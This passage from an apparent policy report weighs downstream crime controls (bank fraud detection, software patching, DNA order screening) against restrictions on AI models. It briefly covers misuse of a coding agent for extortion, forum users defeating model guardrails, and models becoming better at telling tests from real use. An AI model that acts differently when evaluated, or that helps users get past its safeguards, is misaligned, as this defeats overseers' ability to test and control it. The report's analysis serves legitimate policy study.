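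Records of victims' losses avoid part of this problem, because people usually know they have lost money even when no bank recognises the laundering. The doubling of investment fraud losses is therefore better evidence of available cash-out capacity than any count of mules or false documents. But it doesn't show what supplied that capacity, and many victims never report their losses.

### Banks' capacity to investigate

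Detection can have a binding constraint too. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 go to mules. Its software flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 payments. If investigators can check 400 alerts a day and take them in random order, they find about 33 of the 100 mule payments.

| Change | Alerts a day | Mule payments found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,090 | 33 |
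| Software flags 99% of mule payments | 1,099 | 36 |
| Software makes half as many false alarms | 590 | 61 |

Flagging nearly every mule payment barely increases the number that investigators find, because they are already too busy to review every alert. Halving the false alarms almost doubles that number. An AI system that ranked the alerts well could increase it further, but one that only produced more alerts could reduce it.

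Instant payments leave little time for a person to check an alert. More than half of the money that enters British mule accounts leaves within an hour, according to RUSI's analysis in Payments Industry Intelligence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The wash cycle is going digital* (2026) reports that AUSTRAC has a similar concern about terrorist financing, because real-time payments leave less time to detect it. Banks can use software to hold suspicious payments automatically, but each false alarm then delays an honest customer. In Robertson's article, Martyn Higson of the company Fincrime Dynamics points out that criminals can fail without consequence, while a bank that deploys faulty technology risks disrupting its customers.

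Detecting suspicious activity also achieves little unless someone acts on it. Twelve financial institutions filed 34 reports about one apparent money mule between 2015 and 2024, covering $81 million in suspicious activity, according to Paul, Weiss. Investigators may have had reasons to wait, such as watching the person's associates, but the reports were not enough to stop the activity quickly. Urben asked Congress for more translators, data scientists and experienced analysts. AI could do some of that work, particularly translation, and so might make existing reports more useful even if banks detected nothing new.

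Recommendations to buy AI for fraud detection are easier to find than measurements of how much it helps. Robertson quotes specialists from four fraud prevention companies, several of whom recommend machine learning, but none gives a detection rate. Cifas credits its products and services with helping businesses prevent more than £2.4 billion in fraud losses in 2025, but doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary data sharing. The clearest improvement remains the fall in incoming fraud at the worst-affected British firms after the reimbursement rule. Because those firms improved so much once fraud cost them money, the main thing some of them had lacked was probably a reason to invest, rather than the technology.

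### Software flaws waiting for repair

Finding software flaws has become easier for defenders, and fixing them is now the slower step. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a restricted AI model to secure their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

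The backlog probably overstates the danger. Some reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws that the ledger still lists as unfixed. At the 1% exploitation rate for AI-discovered flaws, attackers would eventually use about 50 of the 4,866. But the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more time attackers with similar models have to find it independently.

Finding more flaws won't help much while the maintainers are the constraint. If they can fix 200 flaws in a given period, doubling the number of reports still produces 200 fixes, although they can choose more serious flaws to work on. AI can also write fixes, but a maintainer has to check that each one works and doesn't break something else, and users then have to install it.

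## Downstream controls compared with restrictions on AI models

Fixing a software flaw protects users from every attacker, including those who don't use AI. Restricting an AI model stops only people who depend on that model, but it can affect several steps of a crime at once and work before any harm occurs. Which approach deserves more effort depends largely on how many offenders rely on a model that somebody can still restrict, and on how quickly they could find another.

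### Arguments for acting downstream

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the main defences against misuse must be downstream, because an AI model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful. Phishing campaigns and marketing departments both find people online, learn about them and write each of them a persuasive email. The criminal purpose becomes clear only when the attacker's own software combines these tasks, which the developer can't see. A developer therefore has to refuse a lot of honest work or let most of the harmful requests through. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters, browser protections and staff training, which already work against phishing emails written by people.

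Their argument fits chatbots better than agents. The offender who used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations gave it nearly all the work, so one company's records held the steps of the crime together. A developer that monitors whole accounts can notice a pattern that no single request reveals. The argument still fully applies to scams, where a request for an affectionate message looks like anyone else's, and to open-weight models run on an offender's own computer, where no developer monitors their use.

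Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that training models to refuse creates friction for casual offenders. That friction could matter a lot in crimes with many casual offenders. Booter customers, for instance, often gave up when they could no longer pay through PayPal.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could soon help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks and that society isn't ready. But she rejects trying to permanently stop such abilities from spreading. A misuse policy has to control a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reproducing that ability falls quickly once one developer has achieved it. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a plot of land.

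Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million, and the cost falls to a third every year. After about four years it is $1 million. If the cost falls to a tenth every year, it reaches $1 million in two years. Offenders may not have to wait that long, because they only need one capable organisation to publish the weights of such a model.

A restriction that will eventually fail can still prevent harm until then, as the 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers did for about 18 months. Toner agrees, and supports the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for a while. She therefore disagrees with stricter proposals mostly about how long to hold back an ability and how much surveillance to accept to do so.

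Restrictions can also take useful tools away from defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Google, which added language models to software that tests open-source programs for flaws. If developers made their models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose that help, while determined attackers could train models of their own. Anthropic's Project Glasswing restricts users instead of tasks, but the organisations that get early access tend to be capable already. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme "important but insufficient", because many schools, hospitals and small public agencies can't defend themselves well.

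### Resilience and its slow progress

Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related aim, reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. This is meant to complement controls on which AI systems companies build and how those systems spread. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, call resilience the most neglected defence, and want it to become central. They were announcing a research organisation that will study resilience, so they have an interest in it being seen as important.

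Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to AI resilience. AI developers benefit if the public looks for protection from something other than limits on their products.

The best objection to relying on downstream controls is that many organisations have known for years what they should do and haven't done it. Martin reports that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, blames the growing danger on flaws that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". Under Glasswing, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger. Some British payment firms improved their fraud controls only when a new rule made fraud expensive for them. A hospital that ignored earlier advice to update its systems may well ignore new advice too.

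Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at all three. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, since the president can sometimes do it alone. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is sensible advice, but governments may not improve before the next few generations of AI models are released.

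The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also cites as a precedent the programs that find software flaws faster than any person, which have been free for years and which defenders adopted without any government restriction. The essay acknowledges that some earlier changes in computing were painful, such as when teenagers could knock leading online shops off the internet. The comparison is also incomplete, because those programs find flaws but don't carry out the rest of an intrusion, whereas the best AI models have completed 32-step attacks on simulated networks.

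Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Some downstream controls are just as concentrated, such as pressure on the three banks that served most of the spam trade, or on the Chinese companies that supplied fentanyl precursors. But governments can place several downstream controls in sequence, so someone who steals a password still has to get past a bank's fraud checks. No later restriction can recall an AI model once it has been published.

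### Arguments for restricting models

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Such frameworks typically specify in advance which safeguards a company must have before it releases a model that reaches a certain dangerous ability.

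These companies acted without proof that AI would help. The standard of evidence matters because the evidence is often inconclusive. The 2025 laboratory trial, for example, didn't detect a higher completion rate among novices with AI but couldn't rule out a doubling. Given that result, the model would be left unrestricted if restrictions required evidence that it helps, but restricted if release required evidence that it doesn't.

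Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed. Waiting is bearable with fraud because thousands of small crimes soon provide evidence of whether a control works, but the first clear evidence about pandemic controls could come from a pandemic.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that government-imposed precaution has its own dangers. They think a rule needs stronger justification the more it restricts people on the basis of predicted harm, burdens companies that aren't committing the crime, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They point to the US government's attempts to control encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. A company's voluntary policy avoids most of these objections, but rivals don't have to follow it and the company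 can change it. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers have a great deal of control, through safeguards and testing, over whether people can misuse their AI systems for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. That is true of one company's model, but an offender can choose among models. If nine developers have excellent safeguards and a tenth has none, a criminal can use the tenth developer's model, provided it is capable enough for the task. Amodei hopes that careful companies will pressure the others to match them, and proposes legislation for those that don't, but neither would affect weights that are already public.

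Model-level restrictions have an advantage where AI helps with many steps. In the earlier five-step example, AI raised each step's success rate from 60% to 90%, which increased the whole workflow's success rate more than sevenfold. A downstream control acting on a single later step would have to cut that step's success rate from 90% to about 12% to cancel the gain. Few of the controls in earlier sections were that strong. The comparison assumes, though, that offenders can't get the same help from another model.

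Changing one model can also be cheaper than changing thousands of banks, laboratories and hospitals. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes this argument and the objection that limits on models slow innovation, science and competition, and finds many of the objections compelling.

Another weakness of safety frameworks is their reliance on tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. If they do, a policy that restricts a model only above some threshold fails without anyone noticing. A bank's delay on large transfers doesn't depend on accurate tests of AI models.

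### Evidence on whether model restrictions bind

A model-level restriction binds if it changes what offenders can do. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company launched a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore withheld that class of model from the public for only about two months, and protection has since depended on the safeguards.

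In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests and answers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" more capable models require. This admission is fairly credible because the pause delayed products and cost the company sales, but it also supports Amodei's campaign for legislation. It concerns future models, so it isn't evidence that the classifiers on existing models fail.

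The attacks that rose in autumn 2026 mostly didn't need a frontier model. Martin mentions reports that one popular hacking framework played a part in an attack on the European Commission, but the NCSC found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses with cheap open models or resold access. The attacks would probably have risen even if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview completely out of criminal hands. This suggests that restricting only the most advanced models leaves a lot of ordinary cybercrime unaffected, though the rise doesn't prove that the restriction failed.

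The trade in resold access is harder to interpret. Criminals who pay more than the developer's normal price are paying to avoid the developer's controls, which means the controls hinder them, but those who pay less may only want cheap computing. The NCSC gives no prices, but it lists these resellers among the reasons that attackers' costs have fallen, which fits the second explanation better. Researchers could settle this by recording prices, much as others did for fake Google accounts.

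Older evidence suggests that restrictions do hinder some people. Forum users complained up to the end of 2025 that ways of defeating guardrails soon stopped working, and half of the volunteers who had AI in the British hacking trial ran into refusals. Both findings predate the better open models that attackers now use.

Restricting AI models probably delays the most advanced hacking by a matter of months. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by about seven months on AISI's simulated networks. In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand similarly warned that AI would transform hacking within months rather than years.

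No published study compares offenders before and after they lose access to a model. Withholding a new model can't provide that comparison, because nobody loses access they already had. Account bans could, because a developer knows when it banned an account, and investigators sometimes know when the same group's attacks stopped and resumed. Comparing those dates would help show whether a ban is a nuisance that stops a group for a day or a serious control that stops it for a month. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how offenders use AI, which developers could reduce by publishing how long attacks stop after bans.

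### What downstream controls cost honest people

Downstream controls also harm innocent people. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are money mules, and its software flags 90% of the mules and 1% of everyone else. If the bank closes every flagged account, 900 mules and 9,990 honest customers lose their accounts, or about 11 honest customers for each mule. Human review would prevent most of the wrongful closures, but it costs money, and instant payments leave little time for it.

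A customer who loses an account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent. If the bank has reported its suspicions to the authorities, the law often forbids it to tell the customer, who then can't easily correct a mistake. A record in a shared fraud database can lead other banks to refuse the same person. The burden probably falls most on people whose finances look unusual for innocent reasons, such as migrants who send money home, workers with irregular incomes and charities that operate in war zones. Some of them will turn to cash or informal money transfer, which gives launderers more honest customers to hide among.

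Rules that make banks pay for fraud can lead them to close more honest customers' accounts. Suppose an account earns the bank £50 a year, and there is a 1% chance that its owner will receive stolen money and cost the bank £5,000. The expected loss is £50, so if the risk is even slightly higher, the bank does better by closing the account, even though almost 99 out of 100 such customers are honest. The bank doesn't count the customer's loss. A government could change that by requiring banks to give reasons where possible, hear appeals and compensate people they exclude by mistake.

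Payment companies can also end up deciding which lawful purchases and donations people can make. In 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which no court had convicted of anything. In 2025, the online game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid adult games under pressure from payment companies. Action against counterfeiters' bank accounts worked quickly partly because it didn't need a court, but a lawful business that has annoyed somebody powerful could be cut off just as quickly.

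AI developers also act as private regulators when they ban a customer or decide which questions a model may answer. But a person who loses access to one model can usually find another, whereas a shop that loses both major card networks may not survive. The harm from model-level restrictions is spread across more people. Security testers and biologists run into refusals, and when a company delays a model, everyone who would have used it loses several months of benefits, which could be large if the model helps with medical research.

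### The same tests for both

| Test | Downstream control | Model-level restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders covered | Everyone who needs the step, with or without AI | Only those who need a restricted model |
| Ease of substitution | Days for an online marketplace, a year or more for some precursors | Immediate where an open model is good enough |
| Time bought | Until offenders find a new supplier or method | About seven months for advanced hacking |
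| Cost to legitimate users | Closed accounts, delayed payments, harder access to chemicals | Refusals, delayed models, weaker tools for some defenders |
| Acts before the harm | Yes for patches, precursors and DNA screening, but no for control of ransomware cash-out | Yes, if it binds |

The first two rows usually favour downstream controls. In a hypothetical group of 100 offenders, 60 use AI. Of those, 30 need a model that its developer can restrict, and ten of the 30 can't find a replacement, so a restriction stops ten people. A bank control that half of all offenders avoid stops 50. Counting offenders is only a starting point, because the ten could do more damage than the 50 if AI lets each of them attack hundreds of organisations.

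In the last row, model-level restrictions do better than controls on ransomware cash-out but not better than patches, so it makes little sense to judge "downstream controls" as a single group.

### Four cases

| Case | Likely limit once AI eases the early steps | Most useful downstream control | What a model-level restriction adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware for profit | Victims' willingness to pay | Patches, detection and backups | Fewer attacks while open models lag |
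| Investment scams | Accounts that can receive and move the money | Holds on payments, and liability for the receiving bank | Little, since older models already converse well |
| Synthetic drugs | Precursors | Control of chemical suppliers | Very little |
| Destructive or biological attack | Defenders' detection and repair, or materials and laboratory skill | Secure systems that recover quickly, or DNA screening and control of materials | Potentially a lot, since no need for income limits the attacker |

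Restricting AI models would protect ransomware victims more than it would reduce criminals' income. In the earlier example of a group that can cash out 130 ransoms a month, AI raises break-ins from 100 to 1,000. Without AI, the group would collect 30 fewer ransoms and break into 900 fewer organisations. This benefit lasts only as long as attackers can't do the same with an open model, and the NCSC's findings suggest that they already can for routine attacks.

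Investment scams are a better case for payment controls, because the harm occurs when the victim sends the money. A bank that holds the payment for a day can prevent the loss, whereas an exchange that freezes a ransom can't undo the attack. Restricting AI models would help much less here, because an AI agent in the 2025 trial already persuaded more volunteers than a human did, and withholding newer models wouldn't remove that ability. A developer might still catch a scam company that runs thousands of conversations from one account.

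Drug production depends on goods that no AI model can provide, so governments would do better to watch chemical suppliers and keep looking for new suppliers after a control takes effect.

A destructive attacker wants the damage itself, so the attack has no cash-out step for a bank to block. Whatever keeps ransomware profits flat therefore doesn't limit this attacker, which leaves only the difficulty of the attack, the fear of being caught and the target's defences. One success may also be enough for the attacker, so the fact that most attempts fail offers little protection.

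### DNA order screening

A biological attack still needs physical materials, which gives governments something close to a precursor control. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Toner and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay both recommend better screening. Screening works whether the customer learned from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague, and it can stop an attack before a weapon exists. It can therefore partly substitute for a filter on a model's answers about biology, and it would remain useful if a capable model became public.

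Screening protects only against attacks that require ordered DNA. It has no effect on chemical weapons or on sabotage of a power grid. It can't detect harmful intent in a scientist who has good reason to work with dangerous organisms, and it does nothing for people once a disease has begun to spread, when they need early detection, protective equipment and vaccines. It also covers only the sellers that take part, so its value depends on the law in every country with a DNA industry.

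Nearly every DNA order the screening software flags will come from an honest researcher, because attackers are rare. Staff have to stay careful through years of false alarms, and researchers have to put up with delays. Those burdens are modest compared with having a bank account closed, so DNA screening is one of the more attractive downstream controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since the same controls on materials work against both. But AI could increase the number of people who try to get past those controls. If screening stops 90% of attempts and there is one attempt per decade, the expected number that succeed in getting through is 0.1 per decade. If AI raises the number of attempts to 20, the expected number rises to two. Getting back to 0.1 would require screening that stops 99.5% of attempts, or a restriction on AI models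 that keeps the number of attempts low.

The two kinds of control work well together here. If a restriction prevents half of all attempts and a screen then stops 90% of the rest, 5% of all attempts get through. In practice the share would probably be higher, because the people most able to do without a restricted model are likely to be trained and well funded, and they may also be harder to stop at the screen.

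### Restrictions as a way to buy time

Toner calls the gap between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone an "adaptation buffer". Defenders know during that time what attackers will soon be able to do. If defenders need D months to prepare and the buffer lasts B months, people are exposed for

D − B months, or not at all if B is larger

Suppose a new hacking ability would cause $100 million of damage a month until defenders adapt, which takes them ten months. With no buffer, the damage is $1 billion. With a seven-month buffer that defenders use from the first day, it is $300 million. If they start adapting only when the attacks begin, the damage is still $1 billion, but it starts seven months later. If adapting takes two years, even a fully used buffer prevents less than a third of the damage.

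So a short restriction on AI models is mainly useful for controls that defenders can put in place quickly. Software makers can write and distribute many fixes in seven months. The Linux project, which maintains software that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to Martin. Replacing a hospital's old computers or passing a law on bank liability usually takes longer, so a restriction helps only a little with these unless the work begins well before the dangerous model exists.

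Better forecasts can lengthen the buffer without restricting anyone. Toner recommends more trials of whether models help novices, because such trials give defenders earlier warning. In 2025 she judged that the warning was already clear for models that help novices create known pathogens, and that work on countermeasures should start. The laboratory trial that summer found that models helped novices less than her judgment implied, but preparing too early for a pandemic does little harm.

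Amodei (2026) makes the same case from the developer's side in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slowing the improvement of AI so that risk prevention can keep up. In November he described two ways to do this: limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and rules that block training or deployment until suitable safeguards exist. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers pauses in training because they reward companies for developing better safeguards.

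Buying time has its own risks. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, which would cut that time short. A long restriction can also make defenders complacent. If nobody prepares and a cheaper way to train models then appears, Kapoor and Narayanan expect more damage than if the ability had spread gradually.

Developers could reduce the second risk by tying a restricted model's release to progress in fixing flaws downstream. For a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, Anthropic or a regulator might set a date for general release, publish how many of the serious flaws found with it remain unfixed, and allow one short extension if the number is still high. Hospitals and software makers would then know how long they have to prepare. The extension would have to be short because an open model with the same ability may be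 released before they are ready.
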